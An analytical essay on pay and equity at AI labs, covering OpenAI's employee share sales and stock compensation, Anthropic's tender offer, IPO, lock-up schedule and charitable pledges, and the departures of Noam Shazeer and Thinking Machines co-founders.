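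Some employees probably kept their shares because they expected OpenAI to be worth far more in a year, and the March funding round soon proved them right. But the cap stopped about 75 people from selling more, and some of the unsold stock may have been theirs. Tax gave others a reason to sell less. Particle.news reports that many employees moved remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by a charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can later recommend where the money should go, but can never take it back. Shares donated this way count as unsold, although the employee no longer owns them.

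Even if employees are confident in the share price, that is weak evidence of loyalty to OpenAI as an employer, because they can keep their vested shares when they leave.

### OpenAI as the buyer in August 2026

In the next large employee share sale, OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of using outside investors. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, put the amount at about $7 billion and the valuation at $852 billion, the same as in the March funding round. OpenAI had been preparing the purchase since that round, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The cap, the share price and the number of sellers are not public, so this sale can't be broken down in the way that is possible for 2025.

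OpenAI spends its own cash when it buys employees' shares, but not when an investor such as SoftBank buys them. If OpenAI then cancels the shares it bought, everyone else's stake grows slightly. At an $852 billion valuation, $7 billion is about 0.8 per cent of the company, so an owner of 1 per cent would end up with about 1.008 per cent of a company that had $7 billion less to spend. The remaining owners gained at the sellers' expense if the shares were worth more than OpenAI paid, and lost out to the sellers if they were worth less.

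The $852 billion valuation is also less informative as a price than the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, when five outside groups bought shares at that price. In August 2026, OpenAI reused a price that investors had agreed to in March.

OpenAI expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing in the coming years, so $7 billion for former and current staff was a real sacrifice. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, explained that many OpenAI employees had held fully vested stock for some time, and that a company at that stage comes under pressure to let them sell.

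### What the stock costs and who pays

While employees sold shares from old grants, OpenAI kept making new ones. Stock pay, which averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, came to 46.2 per cent of revenue, according to Fore. The figures are consistent, since $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees is $6 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the year was $13.1 billion, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round at $852 Billion Valuation*, and 46.2 per cent of that is $6.05 billion.

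By this calculation, stock alone accounts for the full 46 per cent, so Fore's description of the figure must be right. Calcalist's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* instead describes it as spending on salaries and employee benefits. Calcalist gives the equivalent share of revenue as 15 per cent at Google and 6 per cent at Facebook in the year before each went public.

If anything, $1.5 million understates the average for a full year's work. OpenAI had a little over 2,000 employees in December 2024. If it reached 4,000 only towards the end of 2025, its average headcount for the year was nearer 3,000, and $6 billion works out to about $2 million per employee.

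OpenAI pays this $6 billion in new shares, which dilutes existing owners. At a valuation of $500 billion, the dilution is about 1.2 per cent, which costs an investor with a $50 billion stake roughly $600 million and an employee with $10 million of stock about $120,000. Early employees therefore help to pay for later hires. Altman owns no equity in OpenAI, according to Fore, so the dilution costs him nothing directly.

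Owners still gain if employees raise the company's value by more than 1.2 per cent. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled between late 2024 and October 2025, which explains why investors accepted the dilution, though it does not show how much of the rise came from paying staff so well. According to Calcalist, OpenAI told investors in summer 2025 that its stock-based compensation would increase by $3 billion by 2030.

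OpenAI itself paid for the August 2026 purchase of employee shares, unlike in earlier sales. It spent about $7 billion in cash, slightly more than all the stock pay it recorded for 2025. The shares probably came from older grants, but the purchase affected OpenAI's accounts as if it had given employees a year's stock pay in cash.

### Bonuses, vesting and caps

In August 2025, while Meta was recruiting its researchers, OpenAI gave one-off bonuses to its research and engineering teams. Calcalist, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that some people received several million dollars. Bonuses of that size could not match Meta's largest offers, but they could compete with its lower offers of about $2 million a year, which many more people were likely to get. Such a bonus does more to keep people if it is paid in instalments to those who remain, because a lump sum with no conditions mainly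 rewards them for having stayed so far.

The share sale, reported that August, was part of the same effort. Clark and Ghaffary both described it as a way for OpenAI to keep staff whom Meta was trying to hire.

The end of OpenAI's vesting cliff in December 2025 probably helps hiring more than retention. Under the earlier six-month cliff, a new employee earning the average $1.5 million of stock a year would have forfeited about $625,000 by leaving after five months. New employees now keep that stock, so they take less risk by joining but have less financial reason to stay through the first six months.

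She cannot sell the stock that quickly, though, because of the two-year rule. Reports of the October 2025 sale differ on how the rule worked. Clark wrote that sellers must have spent at least two years at OpenAI, whereas SiliconANGLE wrote that they must have held their shares for two years. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to leave after 18 months. Under Clark's version, she could not sell her vested shares in the sale if she left then, so she has a strong reason to stay another six months. Under SiliconANGLE's version, she could leave and wait until she had held the shares long enough. Goldman's account of the 2024 sale fits SiliconANGLE's version.

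The cap on each employee's share sales rose from $10 million to $30 million, but OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled in the meantime, so the new cap covered about the same number of shares as the old one. A researcher with a very large holding could take out three times as many dollars but still had about the same fraction of her stake left to sell.

### How a sale can keep people or free them

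Suppose a researcher has $1 million in savings and vested OpenAI stock worth $20 million after tax, and each further year at the company brings her another $6 million after tax. Meta offers her $8 million a year in shares she can sell immediately. If she does not know when she will be able to sell any OpenAI stock, she may well accept, because she could sell Meta's shares to buy a house. A tender offer removes that reason to leave. It also gives her evidence that somebody will pay the price on her statement and that another sale may follow.

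The same sale makes her less dependent on OpenAI. She still cannot sell her unvested stock and would forfeit it by leaving, but she needs it less. Before the sale, when she had only her savings to live on, the year's $6 million of stock would have made her seven times as rich. Now that she has $21 million in the bank, it would make her 29 per cent richer. Economists often assume that equal percentage increases in wealth matter equally to people. On that assumption, the year's stock is worth only about an eighth as much to her as it was before the sale. She can now afford to start a company, take a job at a university or criticise OpenAI in public.

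The calculation overstates the change for anyone who already trusted the price of her shares. If she thought of herself as having $21 million before the sale, selling reduces her risk but adds little to her wealth.

So the effect of a sale depends on why each person was staying and what she would rather do. A sale is most likely to keep someone who likes her work but is tempted by money she can spend now, and most likely to prompt someone to leave if she was staying only until she could afford to go. It may change little for a researcher who would do the job for an ordinary salary. The cap lets OpenAI try to keep people while limiting departures, since large holders get plenty to live on but much of their wealth stays tied to the share price. They still have little reason to remain employees, however, because former staff can join the sales too.

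Departures from OpenAI do not show which effect has been stronger. Many senior employees left in 2026, after the October sale had made hundreds of people rich, and Altman wrote that July that the previous twelve months had not been the company's best. Some may have left because they could now afford to. But Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's work on AI ethics, had been there for less than a year and could not have met the two-year rule. Several of the best-known people to leave, including Shengjia Zhao, went to Meta before the October sale. A better test would compare how many sellers and non-sellers with similar jobs and holdings left after the sale, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

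### Plans for a stock market listing

An IPO would eventually let staff sell shares without waiting for OpenAI to organise a sale. The company filed confidentially for one in early June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported that Altman told employees to expect it "within the next year". Within weeks, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology stocks had become volatile.

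In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, she called the IPO "another fundraise" and told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first, which it did. Altman soon ruled out 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company would be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December), narrows the date to the first half of the year.

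OpenAI is trying to raise more money privately, but investors have been less eager than it hoped. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it had still not completed the round at the start of December. If investors pay that price, staff who sold in August will have missed a rise of more than 40 per cent. Until then, $1.25 trillion is only OpenAI's asking price, and paper fortunes based on it are estimates.

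If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 with the usual 180-day lock-up, most employees will be able to sell their shares freely at some point in the second half of the year. OpenAI will then no longer decide how much each of them may sell or make them wait two years before selling.

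## Anthropic's stock pay, from its 2026 share sale to its IPO

Since 19 November 2026, Anthropic's staff have been able to sell some of their shares on the stock market, which OpenAI's staff are still waiting to do. By one estimate, Anthropic employees' equity was worth $232 billion at the IPO price. Some of them now hold equity worth as much as Meta offered its most expensive recruits, although Anthropic refused to bid for individuals.

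### Standard offers

Anthropic assigns each new employee a level and pays everyone at that level on the same terms, which candidates cannot negotiate. The policy came under pressure in the summer of 2025, when Meta was approaching researchers at every leading lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would not respond to individual offers. On the *Big Technology Podcast* that July, he said this was mainly a matter of fairness, because someone whose name Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He also thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, which money could not buy, and said Anthropic had lost fewer people than other labs.

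Fixed pay also gives staff less reason to seek outside offers, because an offer the lab won't match is useful only to someone prepared to leave. The drawback is that the lab will lose anyone who cares most about money.

Refusing was easier for Amodei because Anthropic's stock was rising so fast. A funding round in March 2025 valued the company at $61.5 billion, and the IPO valued it at about 24 times as much. An employee who turned Meta down while holding $5 million of Anthropic stock could have had as much as $120 million by November 2026, before dilution. As at OpenAI, employees may have stayed for the expected gains in their stock as well as for the mission.

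Anthropic's founders are also paid almost equally. In *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, Gerut (2026) found that each of the seven holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. Her figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the SEC before its IPO and which became public on 26 October. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told her that such equality among founders is unusual and tends to fade as pay becomes more closely tied to people's jobs.

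### Salaries and the cost of staff

The filing gives individual pay only for Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Anthropic also granted each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million RSUs in February 2026, and another 537,000 RSUs in July. At the IPO price, each sibling's RSUs alone are worth about $244 million. They receive the RSUs in quarterly instalments over several years, and only while they remain at the company.

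The filing valued their 2025 stock and option awards at about $13 million. Gerut calculated that the awards would be worth about $330 million if the company reached a $2 trillion valuation.

*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives an average cost across the whole workforce of more than $100,000 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. Despite the word "wages" in the title, this figure probably includes stock and other employment costs as well as cash salary, because an average salary of $1.2 million would be nearly twice what the chief executive earned in 2025.

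Anthropic's reported stock pay may still leave out a lot of stock. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records no cost for RSUs that depend on a stock market listing until the listing happens. The Amodeis' RSUs had this condition. If other employees' RSUs did too, much of their cost will first appear in Anthropic's accounts for the last quarter of 2026, and reported stock pay will jump even if the company has not become more generous.

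### The spring 2026 tender offer

Between February and April 2026, before its IPO, Anthropic ran a tender offer that let employees sell vested stock to investors at a valuation of about $350 billion. The investors were ready to buy up to $6 billion of stock, but employees sold less than the investors wanted, so they received less than $6 billion in total.

The tender was small compared with what the staff owned. Their $232 billion stake at the IPO price was about 15 per cent of the company. If they held a similar fraction in the spring, their stake was worth roughly $54 billion then, some of it unvested, so the buyers were offering to buy only about a ninth of it.

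Employees most likely held back because they expected the price to rise. They could see how quickly the business was growing. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, cites the S-1 as showing revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. When buyers want more shares than sellers will sell, the price is probably too low. Employees might also have expected a better chance to sell soon. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an IPO.

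The IPO valued Anthropic at more than four times the tender's valuation, so stock that an employee sold for $1 million in the spring would have been worth about $4 million in November.

Tax gave some people another reason to wait. For a high earner in California, the combined top rates are a little over 50 per cent on ordinary income and about 37 per cent on long-term capital gains. An employee who had recently exercised her options (used them to buy shares) could qualify for the lower rate by holding the shares for long enough. She would then keep about $630,000 of each $1 million instead of $500,000. That is roughly a quarter more, but the gain is small compared with a fourfold rise in the share price. Holders of RSUs would not benefit because they pay the higher rate anyway.

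Planned gifts may have mattered more than tax. Anthropic adds up to three of its own shares for each share an employee pledges to charity. An employee who sold a $100 share could donate at most $100, while donating the share itself could bring the charity up to $400 of stock. Staff who planned to give therefore had good reason to keep those shares out of the tender.

By November, employees had pledged stock to charity that would have been worth around $5 billion at the tender's valuation, nearly as much as the buyers had to spend. Some of those pledges may have come after the tender, however, and staff had roughly ten times that much stock in total. Pledges could help explain why particular people did not sell, especially long-serving employees with the most generous donation match. But most of the stock that staff kept was not promised to charity, and expected gains better explain why they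 kept it.

### The IPO

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had told investors to expect. This was two months after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

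| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 |

The table's closing price for 20 November, $88.91, comes from Canelakes. MarketWatch gives $88.30, but Canelakes's figure is more likely to be right because it fits the falls she reports of 8.5 per cent that day and 1.4 per cent the following Monday.

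Reports of Anthropic's valuation that week are hard to reconcile. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts it at over $2 trillion early on the first day and $1.27 trillion at the close. The closing figure is below the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, yet the shares finished the day 17 per cent above the IPO price.

These valuations use two different share counts. About 13.4 billion Anthropic shares exist. A fully diluted count adds the shares the company would have to issue for employees' options and RSUs and for certain debts, for a total of around 18 billion. The $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion valuations use the fully diluted count, and the $1.27 trillion valuation uses only existing shares. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and $1.58 trillion on 23 November.

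### What the $232 billion includes

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) also gives the estimate of $232 billion, or $44 million per employee, which can be checked against the S-1. Cameron, citing the S-1, reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options, with an average strike price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity. At $83 a share, the gain is $80.09 on an average option and $144 billion on all the options. The other equity adds $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion.

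The close match suggests that the $232 billion is the pre-tax value of all outstanding staff options and stock units. If so, it includes unvested equity, which people would lose by leaving. It may also include former employees' options, in which case dividing it by the current workforce overstates the average. But it would leave out shares that employees already own from exercising options.

About 2.9 billion options and units are outstanding, so each $1 change in the share price changes their total value by about $2.9 billion. Between the opening trade on 19 November and the close on 23 November, the staff's equity lost about $69 billion on paper, or $13 million per current employee.

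*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gave a much larger number in its headline, a total staff gain of $430 billion "overnight". The founders' shares were worth about $164 billion at the first day's close and the staff's options and units about $277 billion, so the headline probably combines the two groups. The last private investors had paid about $59 a share, so most of this wealth already existed on paper before the IPO.

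### Why the $44 million average misleads

Few Anthropic employees have anything close to $44 million of equity, because the company grew very quickly in 2026 and recent recruits received their stock at much higher prices.

Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes Andrew Benson's estimates of people's holdings by the year they joined, which assume a valuation of $2 trillion. The last column of the table multiplies those figures by three quarters to match the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. All the holdings are estimates and include unvested stock.

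| Year hired | People | Each, at $2 trillion | Each, at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 300 to 500 | $110 million to $400 million | $83 million to $300 million |
| 2024 | 440 to 640 | $200 million to $300 million | $150 million to $225 million |
| 2025 | about 1,360 | $70 million to $95 million | $53 million to $71 million |
| 2026 | about 3,000 | $10 million to $20 million | $7.5 million to $15 million |

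If everyone hired before 2026 holds more stock than everyone hired in 2026, the 3,000 people hired in 2026 have the smallest holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The median employee, about 2,650th from the bottom, is then near the top of that group, with at most about $15 million in stock, a third of the average. The 2026 recruits make up 57 per cent of the staff but hold only 9 to 18 per cent of the stock.

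Benson's ranges are probably somewhat high. The midpoints for the four groups add up to $394 billion, but Benson was dividing a pool of only $331 billion, so the lower ends of the ranges are more believable.

Cameron cites a second estimate, from Hill.com, that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. That is 53 per cent of the workforce, which would put the median just above $10 million, similar to the median from the first estimate.

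The estimates differ more on the largest fortunes. CNBC counted at least 400 early employees with $100 million or more, and Hill.com counted 600. The number could exceed 900 on Benson's figures, even after rescaling. The popular comparison with Los Angeles also depends on the valuation. Smith, who bought Anthropic shares on the first day, writes that the company would have more people worth $100 million than Los Angeles if its valuation reached $2 trillion. With 350 to 400 such people, it would have about as many as Houston, Dallas and Austin combined.

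Amodei argued that it was unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague, but Benson's figures imply that someone hired in 2024 holds between ten and thirty times as much as someone hired in 2026. Standard offers make pay equal on the day of the grant, but when the share price multiplies, a person who joined two years earlier on the same terms may end up with many times more. One argument for this gap is that early employees took a greater risk that their stock would be worth nothing. But the gap depends on when people joined, which is no better a measure of skill than whether Zuckerberg made them an offer.

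Anthropic's stock also gives new employees a stronger reason to stay than longer-serving ones, who include many of the people who know most about how the company builds its models. On a typical four-year schedule, a researcher who joined in January 2024 had vested about 70 per cent of her original grant by the IPO. If that grant was now worth $180 million, she could leave with roughly $127 million. A researcher who joined in January 2026 would have vested less than a quarter of hers, or none if she had a one-year cliff.

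### When staff can sell

Even vested shares cannot all be sold yet. Anthropic releases them from the lock-up in stages, according to MarketWatch, which cites the final prospectus.

| Date | Shares newly available, at most |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

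In the first batch, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day. Fore reports that non-founder employees can sell another 35 per cent after the 2026 results, so the batches in December, January and early February seem to be mainly for outside investors. Further releases follow each set of results. For most holders, the lock-up ends after 180 days, in mid-May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then.

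The first batch was worth up to $26 billion at the IPO price, more than three times what OpenAI's staff sold in August. Nobody outside the company knows how much of it employees sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the total does not show who sold them.

Releasing shares in stages over several months reduces the risk of a price collapse. If all employees could sell at once, many might do so for fear that the others would. The staged release also leaves employees exposed to price changes while they wait. An employee with $12 million of fully vested stock could sell at most $1.2 million on the first day and would have to wait until 2027 to sell more.

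The lock-up gives employees little reason to stay at Anthropic because former employees can sell their vested shares on much the same terms as current employees, as was also the case in OpenAI's recent share sales.

### The donation match

Anthropic's staff have pledged an unusual amount of their stock to charity. About half take part in the company's donation programme, according to Canelakes. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by an employee who joined early enough, and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. If a long-serving researcher gives 10,000 shares at $87.64 each, or about $876,000, charities receive 40,000 shares worth $3.5 million. If a newer employee gives the same number, charities receive 20,000 shares worth $1.75 million.

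TechCrunch estimated that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. The match averages $2.30 for each dollar pledged, and since there are only two matching rates, about two thirds of the pledged stock must come from people who get three for one. The pledges amount to less than a tenth of the staff's equity.

Anthropic pays the match in new stock, so shareholders bear the cost through dilution. Matching shares worth $53 billion at that price would be about 3 per cent of the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the figures Anthropic gave prospective IPO investors included a large non-cash expense connected with this giving. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the matching shares are Class N stock, which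 gives the charities no vote on most matters.

The match also changes how much money can be lost when a researcher leaves or the share price falls. If an employee wants to fund malaria nets with 10,000 shares, her donation is in effect 40,000 shares, and its value depends on Anthropic's success. Stock that someone means to give away may or may not bias her judgement, but the match increases the sum that depends on the share price.

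### Which promises are binding

Anthropic's charitable commitments come in four parts, and the law treats them differently. The table shows their value at the closing price on 23 November.

| Commitment | Approximate value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares into a company it wholly owns |
| Staff pledges | $21 billion | Irreversible once the shares reach a charity or donor-advised fund |
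| Company match | $49 billion | Set out in a formal plan, and depends on the staff's gifts |
| Founders' 80 per cent pledge | $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable |

The Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the IPO price. If so, the first addition would become possible at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has set no timetable for spending the money. It owns the fund, so the transfer alone has not taken the shares out of its control.

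An employee's pledge is firmest once she has transferred the shares, although a donor-advised fund does not have to pass the money on by any particular date. Before the transfer, how binding the pledge is depends on its terms. Press accounts of the programme include the matching rates but not whether employees can withdraw their pledges, so it is safer to count the $21 billion as promised than as given. Many employees could not have completed their gifts yet, since Pollard reports that they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

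The founders' pledge is the largest of the four charitable commitments and the least secure. Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80 per cent of their personal equity. Amodei described the commitment in a January 2026 essay, and the company repeated it in the S-1, which calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments covers only the other three.

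There are reasons to believe the founders will keep their promise. In a talk that Pollard quotes, co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled that he and Amodei were discussing which charities did the most good when they were doctoral students with little to give. Breaking such a public promise would also embarrass them. But only their reputations hold them to it, and the sum involved is now far larger than when they made it. If they keep it in full, each will still have about $4 billion at the IPO price.

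The pledge covers the founders' money but barely affects their votes. Amodei wrote in January that people at the forefront of AI's boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. As Sataua explains, a founder can give away 98 per cent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the IPO and still have a say in how to cast those votes. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, limits the founders' power because it can appoint most of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

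The founders' lock-up can last until 18 November 2027, twice as long as the one for most other holders. Some of the founders' shares may be released around mid-May, which is the earliest they could begin donating on a large scale.

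## Researchers who left despite large stakes: Noam Shazeer and the founders of Thinking Machines

A large stake is less likely to keep a researcher at a company if she would lose little of it by leaving, or if another lab would make up the loss. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to bring him back. Four of the six founders of Thinking Machines Lab left within a year, although founders usually own more of a start-up than other employees do.

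### Google's deal with Character.AI

Shazeer first joined Google in 2000. He co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas pressed Google to develop a chatbot. When Google held back, they left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI, according to Quartz (2026).

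In August 2024 both men returned to Google with about a fifth of Character.AI's staff. *New AI deal* (Griffith and Metz) puts the price of the deal at $3 billion, citing two people with knowledge of it. Later reports, including *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026), give $2.7 billion. Shareholders received about $2.5 billion, a figure on which the sources agree more closely. Character.AI's managers told staff that investors would get $88 a share, about 2.5 times the price in a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $1 billion, according to a report in The Information cited in *The Excuses Change, the Hackquisitions Remain the Same* (Siegler).

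Griffith and Metz's sources said that Shazeer owned 30 to 40 per cent of the company and stood to receive $750 million to $1 billion. Those sums are 30 and 40 per cent of $2.5 billion, so their accuracy depends on the estimate of his stake. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*, which relays *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he made hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the lower end. Shazeer was paid for shares he already owned, as Alexandr Wang was at Scale AI, but the deal also required Shazeer to return to work at Google.

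Christopher Manning, who directs Stanford's AI laboratory, called Shazeer "clearly a great person in that space" and then asked, "Is he 20 times as good as other people?"

### Hiring people without buying their company

A company that buys a start-up gets its shares, along with its patents, contracts, debts and staff. In a licence-and-hire deal, the company pays to use the start-up's technology and separately hires the people it wants. The start-up uses the fee to pay off its investors and carries on without its founders. Google's licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still license the same technology to others.

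Microsoft had made a similar deal in March 2024, when it paid the start-up Inflection more than $650 million and hired almost all of its employees. Amazon made one with Adept in June for at least $330 million. People involved in such deals told Griffith and Metz that the large companies wanted to avoid scrutiny from competition regulators, who can delay or block a merger. Siegler calls the deals "hackquisitions" and suspects that the buyers barely use the technology they license.

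*Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid merger review. Google replied that it owned no part of Character.AI. The department had not accused Google of wrongdoing, but it can challenge a deal even if the deal did not require a formal review.

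Employees who stay behind can do badly, because they hold stock in a company that has just lost its founders. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) reports that days after the announcement, about 100 Character.AI employees at a staff retreat in California grilled Dominic Perella, the company lawyer who had become interim chief executive, about the future. They got better terms than many others left behind. Their unvested options kept vesting with a guaranteed payout based on the $88 share price until the end of July 2026, paid from a fund financed by the licence fee.

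The people a buyer hires through a licence-and-hire deal can leave again, which is the deal's weak point for the buyer. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer often pays part of a founder's money only if he stays. A licence-and-hire deal can include something similar, and Amazon offered a $100 million retention bonus to the Adept employees who joined it. But money a founder has already received for his old shares gives him no reason to stay.

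The buyer may also have less legal protection against competition. California enforces almost no non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. It makes an exception for owners who sell their stake in a business, who can make a binding promise not to compete with it. A company that insists it bought no stake would find that exception harder to use.

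### Shazeer's second departure

Google made Shazeer a vice president of engineering. He led its Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Dey and Cai report that he got much of the credit for closing the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT.

On 17 June 2026, Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. He called it "a difficult decision to move on", praised his colleagues at Google and gave no reason. Sam Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began.

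Money is an obvious possible motive, since OpenAI had filed for an IPO that month and its stock could rise faster than Google's. But Shazeer had probably made at least $750 million two years earlier, so he needed more money less than almost anyone else in the field. He had also quarrelled with colleagues on Google's internal forums about politics and gender identity, and Varnham O'Regan and Woo report that Google deleted some of his posts, but he has not linked this to his leaving.

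Shazeer may have waited to leave until his obligations to Google had nearly ended. The two-year guarantee on Character.AI options expired six weeks after he announced his departure, and his own obligations may have run for the same period. His contract is private, so this is a guess.

Dean and Vinyals left Google in August to start a company called Discovery Loop. All three leaders of Gemini had now announced their departures within about two months, which suggests causes at Google as well as in Shazeer's own circumstances.

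### The founders of Thinking Machines

Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with a group largely from OpenAI. She had hired about 20 people from OpenAI before she announced the company, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Some of her co-founders later returned to OpenAI.

| Co-founder | Left | Went to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
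| Andrew Tulloch | Late 2025 | Meta | Personal reasons, according to the company |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Disputed |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | Health |

The accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Murati told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, told her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him and that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. He may therefore well have been about to leave whether or not the allegation was true. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, got no statement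 on the record from Zoph or either company. Zoph left OpenAI again in June, without a public explanation.

Weng wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She wanted more predictable, narrower work. A day later OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* doubts that this job is calmer. It may still be easier, because a researcher with a single project does not have to run a company. Nothing in the public record contradicts her explanation.

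By May 2026, before Weng left, 13 of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members had gone. After she left, only two of the six co-founders remained, Murati and John Schulman.

The founders' stakes are not public. Investors valued Thinking Machines at about $12 billion in July 2025, so a 1 per cent stake was worth $120 million on paper. *AI startup founders are in flux* (Axios, 2026) gives a valuation of $8 billion before the $2 billion of new money, which implies $10 billion after it. By late 2025 the company was discussing a round at $50 billion, which would have made a 1 per cent stake worth $500 million before dilution.

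How much the departing founders gave up depends on their vesting terms. Zoph and Metz left eleven months after Thinking Machines launched. If their stock had a one-year cliff starting at launch, they would have forfeited all of it, but founders often negotiate better terms.

A stake that looks enormous can be worth less to its owner than a smaller amount of safer stock. By January 2026 Thinking Machines had released one product, a tool for adapting other developers' models. Suppose a founder owned 1 per cent of the company and thought it had a one-in-ten chance of reaching $100 billion and would otherwise fail. Her stake would have an expected value of $100 million but a 90 per cent chance of being worth nothing. She might sensibly prefer $50 million of OpenAI stock, some of which she could probably sell at the next tender offer. All four founders went to companies whose stock was easier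 to sell or closer to becoming so.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return. The same person thought Simo wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is one unnamed person's view, but such a motive would explain why OpenAI might pay more for a competitor's founder than for an equally able researcher elsewhere.

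Axios adds that many AI founders are primarily researchers and are less attached to a company as such, and that investors now let founders sell some shares early. The point about early sales fits Shazeer, who had already cashed out of one company, better than it fits the founders of a start-up barely a year old.

### Computing power, influence and technical freedom

Researchers also change labs to do work they cannot do where they are. A young lab has few customers and can devote most of its chips to research, but it may struggle to get enough chips. Google designs its own, and the other big labs buy enough from Nvidia to get priority. A researcher whose idea needs a very large experiment may have to join a big lab to try it.

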